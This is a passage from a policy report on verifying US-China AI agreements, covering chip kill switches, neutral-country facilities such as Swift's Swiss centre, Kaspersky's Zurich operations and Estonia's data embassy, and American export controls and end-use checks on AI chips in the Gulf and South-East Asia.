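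A narrower veto would reduce the danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying it only to chips for AI research. Chips that serve the public would run under basic rules that nobody could withdraw, so a false halt would delay research without shutting down hospitals or banks. But the parties would again need inspectors or a trusted cluster to check that the protected chips were not doing secret research.

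Outsiders could also misuse a kill switch, as NVIDIA argued when China questioned the company about the H20. If either of two signatures can halt the chips, a hacker needs to steal only one to shut them down.

### Military secrets

Governments would be extremely reluctant to admit foreign auditors to data centres used to design weapons or analyse intelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, sceptics argue that even at commercial sites, states would refuse monitoring equipment that might leak secrets. In an online discussion of that article, one commenter objected that inspectors would never see a classified site. Another replied that chip tracking could show whether any hidden site had enough chips to matter, and that other states could penalise a government that closed a known site to inspectors.

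Aarne and Petrie would put flexHEG devices in military data centres too. These sites could operate without any outside connection, and only short, signed statements of compliance would leave them. A rival would learn very little about the weapons from a statement that no training run had exceeded the limit that month. But the statement would cover only the chips inside the enclosures, and inspectors would still need to enter occasionally to look for tampering and for other chips.

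Exempting military sites could undo the agreement, although it would be simpler. An army that used AI widely might want enough chips to train a leading model, and the other side would have to trust that none of those chips were being used to train a forbidden model.

### Giving up a lead

The leading country gives up more under joint control than the one behind. Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer a promise that its AI will not threaten anyone's security, which would let it keep its advantage. A country falling behind would want firm limits early, while it still had the military and economic strength to bargain for them.

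In Plan A, China signs partly because it is behind in AI and would benefit from an enforced agreement that keeps the two countries level. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in many other technologies, from batteries to industrial robots. China's leaders may not believe that eight months will decide anything. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. But both countries have to want one at the same time.

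Fear of a disaster could give them a common reason. Aarne and Petrie model the choice between keeping an agreement and breaking it first. In a simplified version, the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The side that breaks the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. If c is the chance of a catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

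(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5

With no risk of catastrophe, this comes to about 1.13, so a side gains by cheating. Once the risk exceeds about 11 per cent, the value falls below 1 and each side does better to keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie's fuller calculation gives a similar threshold of around 10 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much a government wants to win, and would rise to one in three if victory were worth twice as much as the present balance.

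### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but they are far from adopting either proposal. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

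An incident channel lets officials warn each other when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give them access to each other's data centres or a key to each other's chips. No known agenda for the dialogue includes inspections or shared computing.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the American government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Engineers from both countries could test seals, network taps or a small trusted cluster long before their governments agreed on any limits. Plan A would need this work to start early because its monitoring equipment is one to two years away, even by the project's own estimate. Friedman says the core work on verification either has not begun or is not on track.

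## Facilities placed in a third country to win trust

Companies and governments have placed sensitive equipment in a third country to win trust. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, has a data centre in Switzerland. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, moved data processing there. Estonia keeps copies of state records in Luxembourg. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, has both Iran and Israel as members. However, no known data centre on neutral ground holds AI chips that two rivals share.

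| Facility | Who owns the equipment | Whose law applies | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's Swiss centre | Swift, a cooperative owned by banks | Swiss law on the site; Belgian and EU law for the company | People Swift authorises |
| Kaspersky's Zurich operations | Kaspersky | Swiss law on the site; Russian law for the company | Kaspersky staff, and approved visitors who review code |
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia, in a room that Luxembourg provides | International and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's | People Estonia authorises, and Luxembourg officials in an emergency |
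| SESAME | The organisation, in buildings that Jordan provides | Its statutes and, as far as is known, Jordanian law | Scientists from member states and elsewhere |

### Payment data beyond the reach of a subpoena

Swift used to keep a copy of every message in each of its two data centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. A payment between two French banks therefore left a record in the United States, where the Treasury could subpoena it. *PL&B International E-news, Issue 61*, from Privacy Laws & Business, recounts that the press revealed this in June 2006. Encryption could not solve the problem, because Swift's central systems have to decrypt some messages to check them.

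According to a chronology on the blog Surveillant Identity (2014), Swift announced its plan for a Swiss centre on 4 October 2007, while Belgium's privacy regulator was investigating the company. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* gives the cost of the new system as €150 million and the centre's expected opening as the end of 2009 at the latest. Swift chose Switzerland for its infrastructure, skilled workers and data-protection law, and did not mention neutrality. It also wanted more capacity and lower costs.

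The Swiss centre holds the second copy of messages sent within Europe, a copy that previously went to the United States. According to Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a message between two European banks now stays in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The move protected only part of the traffic, because all three centres store the message when a European bank pays an American one.

The move to Switzerland worried supporters of the American programme. In March 2009 Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge who had assessed the programme for the European Commission, warned that the move might seriously weaken it, according to Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009). In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement that would have given American authorities access to the European data, and in May the Commission began talks on a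 new one. The Treasury now had to negotiate with the European Union for records it had previously been able to demand in the United States.

Placing a data centre in Switzerland did not protect Swift from spying. Data Center Dynamics' *Local police brought in to protect Swiss SWIFT data center* notes that in 2013 both of Swift's European sites were found to be under surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Swiss police guarded the Swiss site in 2022, after Swift cut off some Russian banks, and De Boer's *SWIFT HQ in Switzerland to be given police protection to avoid sabotage* describes fears of an attack. Switzerland's traditional neutrality did not keep those banks connected or make the building safe from retaliation.

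### A Russian supplier in Zurich

Kaspersky's customers worried instead that a government controlling the company could use its antivirus software to spy. Such software can read almost everything on a computer and receives frequent updates from its maker. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned Kaspersky's products from federal networks.

On 15 May 2018 Kaspersky (2018) announced that it would move much of its work from Russia to Zurich. The company told DW that it was moving to a "neutral region". It would transfer data from customers in Europe, North America and several Asia-Pacific countries to Zurich by the end of 2019. It would also assemble and digitally sign its software in Switzerland, and open a "Transparency Center" where outsiders could examine the source code. An independent Swiss organisation would supervise this. The founder, Eugene Kaspersky, promised a log of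 every access to the data (Fortune, 2018).

Kaspersky kept many of these promises. Two data centres in Zurich began processing European users' data in November 2018, when the first Transparency Center opened. Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia* later reported that the transfer was complete for data from Europe, the United States and Canada. Kaspersky now lists 13 such centres worldwide, where visitors can compile the software from source code and compare it with the public version. British inspectors struggled for years to make the same comparison with Huawei's products. An accounting firm also audits Kaspersky, but the company's description of the initiative does not mention the permanent supervisor it had promised to help create.

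The United States still tightened its restrictions. In March 2022 the Federal Communications Commission put Kaspersky on its list of companies that pose an unacceptable security risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the company's antivirus and cybersecurity software altogether. Kaspersky could not make new sales in the United States from 20 July or supply updates from 29 September.

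The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains why the Swiss operations made so little difference. Kaspersky's founder lived in Russia, much of the software was developed there, and a Russian company owned the rights to it. Russian law obliged Kaspersky to help the security services if they asked, which the company did not dispute. In the published reasoning, the Commerce Department used the Swiss servers only as one of several facts showing that the sales involved foreign property, a condition for it to act at all.

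Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately collect sensitive data about Americans, and offered to change its American staffing and operations and add technical safeguards. The department replied that employees in Russia would still have remote access to the systems, and that managers could change internal data policies at any time. It added that code review could not prevent Kaspersky from withholding an update that protected certain customers, or from telling Russian hackers which computers had a weakness.

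The ban exempted training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational. This suggests that the department objected mainly to Russian-controlled software running on American computers, wherever the servers were.

Moving to a neutral country helped Swift because the dispute was about where it stored its data. Kaspersky's critics distrusted the people who wrote and updated its software, most of whom were still in Russia. The comparison is imperfect because relations between Russia and the West collapsed after 2022, which might have doomed any Russian security company. It is also unclear whether the Swiss operations delayed the ban. But the department's reasoning applies to AI chips too. If a Chinese company used NVIDIA chips in Zurich, NVIDIA would still sign the firmware and be subject to American law.

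### Immunity for a room of servers

Estonia runs many public services online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. It wanted copies of its essential records abroad so that the state could keep working if it lost its servers at home. The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed the treaty for a data embassy in Luxembourg on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg expected the site to start operating in early 2018. However, a Luxembourg government web page dates the embassy to 2015.

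The Estonian government's chief information officer told Euronews (2019) that the room was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The treaty's terms are more limited. They appear in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* 7185 (2017), the Luxembourg government's bill to approve the treaty. Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law. According to the government's explanatory note, the site is not legally an embassy, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to the agreement, and nobody who works there receives immunity.

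The building and its contents do receive strong protection:

- No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's permission, and nobody may search the premises or requisition them. In a fire or other dangerous emergency, Luxembourg may assume it has permission.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, so a court cannot order its seizure.
- The data count as Estonian state archives, which are inviolable wherever they are in the room. Estonia may encrypt its communications.
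- Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own.

Estonia may use the premises only for the agreed purpose. If the two countries disagree about the treaty, each appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third. Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand over the equipment only to Estonia.

Estonia wanted these terms in writing because it was unsure whether older diplomatic law covered servers. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask, who worked on the project, says Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court. In the same article, the legal scholar Ian Walden doubts whether the Vienna Convention's rules are enforceable.

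No known dispute has tested the Estonian treaty either. Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to the EU and NATO, and Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* says Estonia chose Luxembourg because it was a trusted ally with secure, state-owned data centres. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in 2021. These arrangements show that a friendly host will promise not to look at another state's data, but they offer no evidence about how a host would act under pressure from a great power.

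### A research centre shared by hostile states

SESAME is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine in which fast electrons produce very bright X-rays for studying materials. Work on the site north-west of Amman began in January 2003, and Jordan's king opened the facility on 16 May 2017 (Rabinovici, *From dreams to beams*, 2023). Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinians and Turkey. Israel and Iran have no diplomatic relations, and Turkey and Cyprus are in a long dispute over the north of the island (The World, 2018).

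SESAME's founding document, the *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications*, made Jordan responsible for the land and buildings. Germany provided parts from a dismantled synchrotron in Berlin. A council runs the organisation. Its eight members have one vote each, and UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has a ninth. The budget, the research programme and the choice of director each need a two-thirds majority, so any four votes can block them, but Jordan cannot do so alone.

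The statutes also bar members from trying to influence the director or staff. A member that owes more than the current year's contribution normally loses its vote. Expelling a member for breaking the rules requires all the others to agree, so neither Israel nor Iran could expel the other without the support of every remaining member.

This arrangement has survived a conflict involving two of its members. In April 2026, the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026) described a continuing conflict that mainly involved Iran, Israel and the United States. In June 2026, a web page from the ESRF, a European synchrotron that hosted a SESAME council meeting, still listed both Iran and Israel as members. Neither government had given up its membership, though this does not show that their scientists were still working together.

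One reason may be that SESAME has little worth stealing. Its statutes forbid secret research and classified military work, and require the centre to publish its results or make them available. A member that seized the machine would learn almost nothing new. In a shared AI data centre, the members would want to keep their AI models secret from one another, and a member that seized the chips could put them to military use the next day. SESAME would be a better precedent for a laboratory where rivals tested seals or chip-imaging methods together and published what they found.

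### What the host can still do

The Estonian treaty and SESAME's statutes are two kinds of legal instrument. A third is the headquarters agreement, a treaty between an international organisation and the state where it has its offices. One example is the UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024). It lets the institute own property, sign contracts and go to court in Britain, and gives it immunity from British courts within set limits. Its immunity from execution means that officials cannot seize its property to enforce a judgment.

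| Instrument | What it forbids the host to do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inviolability of premises | Enter, search or seize without permission | Entering in an emergency; ending the agreement with notice; cutting off the electricity in breach of its duties |
| Headquarters agreement | Put the organisation on trial or seize its property, within the agreed limits | Controlling everything outside the gates, including roads and electricity |
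| Ownership by an international organisation | Treat the equipment as its own | Entering and searching under its own law, unless another agreement forbids it |

SESAME's statutes give the organisation the legal capacity it needs to do its work, but contain no provision making its premises inviolable. SESAME and Jordan have no publicly known headquarters agreement. If there is none, the other members depend on Jordan's goodwill and its interest in keeping the centre for protection against a Jordanian police search.

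An AI treaty could combine all three. An international organisation would own the chips, a headquarters agreement would protect it from the host's courts, and an inviolability clause would keep the police out. The drafters would still have to close two gaps found in the Estonian treaty. It does not specify who decides whether there is an emergency, so an official could claim there was a fire in order to enter. Its arbitration process is also slow. If the parties fail to appoint arbitrators, they have to wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to do so, which would give a host ample time to misuse any chips it had seized and could operate.

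### The World Economic Forum's framework

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain & Company published a framework for digital embassies. *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) defines these as secure digital spaces in a host country where a guest country's data and computing remain under the guest country's law. The framework is a starting point for negotiations and is not binding.

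It distinguishes two legal routes. Countries can sign a treaty, as Estonia and Luxembourg did, or the host can pass a law that lets foreign rules apply. Bahrain has such a law for cloud computing, and Saudi Arabia has drafted one for AI. A law is quicker to introduce than a treaty, but the host's parliament or ruler can presumably change it without asking the guest.

The main addition to the Estonian model is computing. Estonia can store its records in encrypted form and keep the key at home, whereas AI chips normally have to decrypt data before working on them. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) therefore calls for agreements to specify who has physical access and how the data are protected during processing. Its framework recommends keeping each country's work physically separate and using confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from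 the rest of the machine. Even with these measures, physical access to the chips would remain a concern for the guest country.

The framework also recommends that agreements require a log of every request by the host state for access. A joint commission could regularly review monitoring data and audit results. Operators should rehearse moving the work elsewhere, and the guest should be able to take its data and programs when it leaves. The framework suggests temporary protections in case the host's own demand for computing rises suddenly and leaves too little for the guest. This danger hardly arises when a facility only stores records.

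The framework is meant for countries that broadly trust each other, starting with political allies. It offers rivals no way to check each other's chips, and some of its protections would make checking harder. A guest could easily hide a forbidden training run in an inviolable room where it decides who may enter and uses encryption that no intermediary can unlock. A neutral site under an AI agreement would need a different rule that keeps the host's police out but gives inspectors from every party a right to enter.

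### From stored records to 130 megawatts

Immunity may be much harder to obtain for a large AI data centre than for a server room because of its size. The World Economic Forum estimates that one AI training site may need at least 200 acres of land, and that the largest AI sites can use 19 million litres of water a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people uses. A host could let Estonia have a room with little effect on anyone else, but giving up control over a site this large would affect neighbours, water supplies and the national grid, all of which the host has to regulate.

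Size also determines how long a facility could run on its own generators. Suppose a data embassy uses 50 kilowatts and its generator produces 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel. If the host cut the power, the embassy would need

50 kW × 24 hours ÷ 4 ≈ 300 litres a day

and could store enough fuel for a month. At 130 megawatts before cooling, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 780,000 litres a day, or 26 large tanker lorries, all of which would have to use the host's roads.

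Luxembourg has little to gain from taking the copies of Estonia's land register that it hosts, because they are vital to Estonia but of limited use to anyone else. A host would be much more tempted to seize AI chips. Other states might also object to the site. Those that had not signed the treaty between the host and its guests would not be bound by it, and could refuse to sell chips to the site, sabotage it or press the host to close it. The police guard at Swift's Swiss centre suggests that hosts already take such risks seriously for far smaller facilities.

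The operator's nationality may undo some of the benefit of a neutral location, because both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, their share of investment was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated projects accounting for 5 per cent of total investment, though this figure is probably too low because public information is scarce.

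These are rough estimates, since Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, the American share by value would be about 75 per cent. A neutral country that wanted a big cloud company to run a shared site would therefore probably hire an American one, and China could raise the same objection that the Commerce Department raised against Kaspersky. An agreement would have to settle who runs the site as well as where it is. The international organisation could perhaps employ its own operators.

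## AI data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia

Several countries in the Gulf and South-East Asia already host large AI data centres under American rules. Most of the chips are American designs, so the United States can decide who receives them, who may use them and what their suppliers have to report. It wrote the rules to keep advanced chips away from China, not to reassure both countries. American officials visit data centres abroad to enforce these rules, but no inspector yet does so under an AI treaty.

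### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirements for AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and other countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that the department did this because Chinese organisations were using third countries to obtain or access restricted technology.

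Both Gulf states then negotiated for better terms. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Its best-known project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. One gigawatt would power about 770,000 H100s and their servers, not counting cooling. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. It made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in detail.

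The UAE gained much wider access to AI chips in July 2026. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lists who may receive them there without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed; excludes contractors and state-owned companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
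| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | No licence needed until 6 April 2027; after that, they must have become US companies or apply again |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence needed, but the Commerce Department intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless the department approves them |

The exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The buyer does not have to be listed, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). An unlisted investor could therefore pay for chips that a listed company installs and uses, so the list does not show who owns the chips.

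The rule does not require hardware safeguards or regular inspections of the chips. It says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to prevent diversion. Any stricter terms would have to be in agreements that the two governments or the companies have not made public.

Politics influenced the decision. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, as well as its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The treatment of MGX was more controversial. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), the firm had invested $2 billion using a digital currency issued by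 a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

The July rule gave Saudi Arabia no such list, so Humain still needed licences. Neither Gulf arrangement gives China or an international body any right to check the chips.

### The American rule of November 2026

Companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced AI chips without a licence until November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how South-East Asian countries rose up the list of chip importers as data centres opened to serve Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could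 provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The new rule took effect on 19 November, and one part of it covers data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo.

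This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure of about 750. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, since an earlier American rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. It would be high for a treaty, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would make owners declare any group of more than 16 H100s, and 760 H100s could finish the smallest training run the draft bans in about 15 days.

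The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites.

Suppliers must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the authorities will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a customer from outside China can also trigger the rule if it trains AI models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that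 choose products for online shoppers.

A second part of the US rules requires a licence for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if their suppliers report the parties, destination, product and quantity of each sale every month. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a two-tier system that favours American cloud companies over local ones. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to data centres run by American companies.

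These reports are less useful than the register in the draft treaty. The required details, as the National Law Review lists them, do not include serial numbers, so an inspector could compare totals but could not match a particular chip to a sale. The reports also do not cover what happens to the chips after the sale.

A court could reject the controls on renting chips remotely while leaving in place the licence requirement for shipping them. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it had not become law by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every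 part of its rule.

### Singapore's offer and Malaysia's rules

Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, responded to the rule on 17 November by offering to facilitate American checks on companies in his country. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, he said the government tracks how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips. He also pointed out that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of NVIDIA's chip revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Sales figures alone would therefore be a poor guide to where inspectors should look.

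The offer built on earlier cooperation. In June 2025 American officials checked delivered chips on site at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and denies diverting any to China. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist in late November 2026, some 17 months after the visit, as Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports. Investigations were still under way in both countries.

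On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told reporters, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that he wants more than a location check because the United States also needs to know "who can use it from the other side of the world". The standard has no known text or timetable. Helberg promised only that trustworthy organisations would keep their access to American technology.

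Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against businesses that break its own laws or use the country to evade foreign controls. Its Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and FBI gave little help with Singapore's investigation, especially into the American server maker Super Micro, despite repeated requests.

Malaysia has relied more on its own permit and disclosure rules. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for high-performance American AI chips that enter or leave the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors could compare the two. If a site reported 10,000 H100s but used enough electricity for 20,000, they would have good reason to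 visit.

### What an end-use check can find

Visits like the one to Megaspeed are called end-use checks. Officers may carry one out before the government grants a licence, to find out whether the buyer is a real business and a suitable recipient. They can also check after delivery whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. During a visit, they can look at the equipment, question staff and review shipping and business records. They normally need the host government's cooperation, and they do not usually dismantle chips or test their firmware.

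If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it may add the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export American goods to that company. A company can get off the list by showing its good faith. In 2024, BIS removed three companies, one of them in the UAE, after verifying them (*Removals From the Unverified List*, 2024). The list lets officials act when they cannot verify a company, without proving that anyone diverted goods. A treaty inspectorate might find a similar list useful.

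Few officers do this work. In 2023 researchers at CNAS, the US think tank, reported that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The number may have risen since, but Megaspeed's purchases give an idea of the task. If each chip cost $40,000, an assumed price, $4.8 billion would buy 120,000. At 72 chips per rack and ten minutes per rack, a full count would take two people

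120,000 ÷ 72 × 10 minutes ≈ 280 hours

or 35 working days. In one day they could check 48 of the 1,667 racks. If 1 per cent of the racks were empty, they would have slightly less than a 40 per cent chance of finding one.

Even a full count of the chips would not show who was renting them. Officers would also have to examine customer accounts and ownership records, and a front company with convincing papers might still go undetected.

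### Checking from a distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) groups them by whether they verify where a chip is, who obtains or uses it, or what it is doing.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | Effective evidence of where chips are | Expensive and needs many staff |
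| Video inspection, or a tour directed by an auditor | Needs fewer resources | The operator can stage the scene or use AI to fake the video |
| Timed replies from chips | Cheap and almost immediate | Reveals little while chips are in transit or storage |
| Checks on a customer's owners | Can stop a bad sale beforehand | Does not monitor the chips after the sale |
| Comparing declared use with business records | Uses information that is already public | Does not show what the chips actually compute |

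Avellar recommends combining these methods. Chips could routinely answer timed messages, and an unusual result could lead to a video inspection or a visit. BIS could then reserve its officers for the riskiest exports. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar does not expect this to give it enough resources. Private auditors could do some of the work, though the United States has no system for accrediting them.

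Video tours suit export control, which only has to make smuggling more expensive. A tour that stops half of all smugglers may be well worth its cost. A treaty partner would want stronger evidence, since a state with a large budget could afford to fake the video and might need to succeed only once.

Remote methods are also weakest at answering Helberg's question of who is using a chip. To find that out, the United States still relies mainly on records that data centres keep about their own customers. A dishonest operator could falsify those records, and the methods that locate chips would not detect it.

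### Tests before export and the Chip Security Act

American rules also provide for outside testing of chips before export. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licences to sell certain chips, such as NVIDIA's H200, to China. One condition is that the chip undergo "independent, third-party testing in the United States to verify its performance specifications".

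Other conditions cap sales to China and Macau at half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers, and require Chinese recipients to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote access. The government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from NVIDIA and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a House committee released.

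The test measures whether the chip is slow enough to export, which is an American concern. A Chinese buyer would care more about whether the chip contains a backdoor, the issue in the H20 dispute, and a performance test would probably miss one. The buyer would also have little reason to trust a laboratory in the supplier's country. Still, the rule shows that a government can make independent testing a condition of sale. Two rival states could go further by each choosing a laboratory and agreeing on tests for tampering as well as speed.

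The proposed Chip Security Act would go further and require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to compulsory on-chip mechanisms that are untested and perhaps infeasible, and warns that they could damage worldwide trust in American chips. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but it will not become law until Congress passes the defence bill and the president signs it.

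The industry's concern about trust is reasonable, even though it also has a commercial interest in avoiding new duties. A location check might reassure China if both sides had designed it, but one that Congress imposed on exports would look like the tracking function China's regulator already feared. The Tech Portal also mentions reports that the United States hid trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. Such trackers may help enforce export rules, but they are also undisclosed devices that the supplier's government has added to the hardware.

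### Why these hosts are not neutral

Joint control requires an arrangement that no single party can change alone. In the Gulf and South-East Asia, the United States sets the terms and can revise them without the host's consent. Singapore's companies could buy chips freely before the November announcement, but needed licences within days of it. G42 had licence-free access for 270 days, after which it would have to become an American company or request access again.

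The United States can also punish a host that does not cooperate. According to the Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. Singapore and Malaysia may have good reasons of their own to stop smuggling, but they would risk their chip supply by treating American and Chinese requests alike.

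China has no comparable role. It does not help choose the approved companies, does not receive the monthly reports and does not take part in inspections, and the rules are mainly meant to limit its access. If China proposed to send inspectors to Singapore, the American rules would not oblige an operator to admit them. Chinese officials would have to rely on the host's goodwill or on findings that the United States chose to share.

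The rule would affect even a site in a traditionally neutral country. Suppose the United States and China put 10,000 NVIDIA chips in Switzerland and let a Chinese company use 1,000 H100s' worth of them. The supplier would need an American licence, because the limit of about 760 applies worldwide. If the United States later withdrew from the project, it could refuse licences for replacement chips. A data embassy, in which the host promises not to enter the building, would not prevent this.

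The parties could partly solve the problem by covering the supply of chips and spare parts in the treaty, so that no single government could cut it off. They could also use chips from several suppliers. China would probably want some Chinese chips in any shared site, and the United States would then face the same questions about hidden circuits.

### What the arrangement does well

Even so, these export controls provide working inspection rights, which the plans for AI treaties lack. American officials have been inside data centres abroad, host governments have helped them, and the agency can act when it is dissatisfied. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let the United States or China block a challenge inspection. An operator in Singapore can also refuse to cooperate, but it may then lose its supply of chips.

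The rules also produce much of the information that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an international inspectorate to collect. American suppliers now report on exports, Malaysia plans to collect data on power use, and data-centre operators have to know who owns their customers. Under a treaty, the two sides could ask the host to send these records to both of them. Avellar suggests that export controls offer a chance to test methods that could later help verify an AI agreement.

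Host countries would have to be part of such an agreement in any case. If the Institute for Progress's estimate is right, inspectors who visited every data centre in China at the end of 2026 could miss a quarter of the computing power available to Chinese companies. A limit on computing power that applied only within the United States and China would leave both free to rent more elsewhere.

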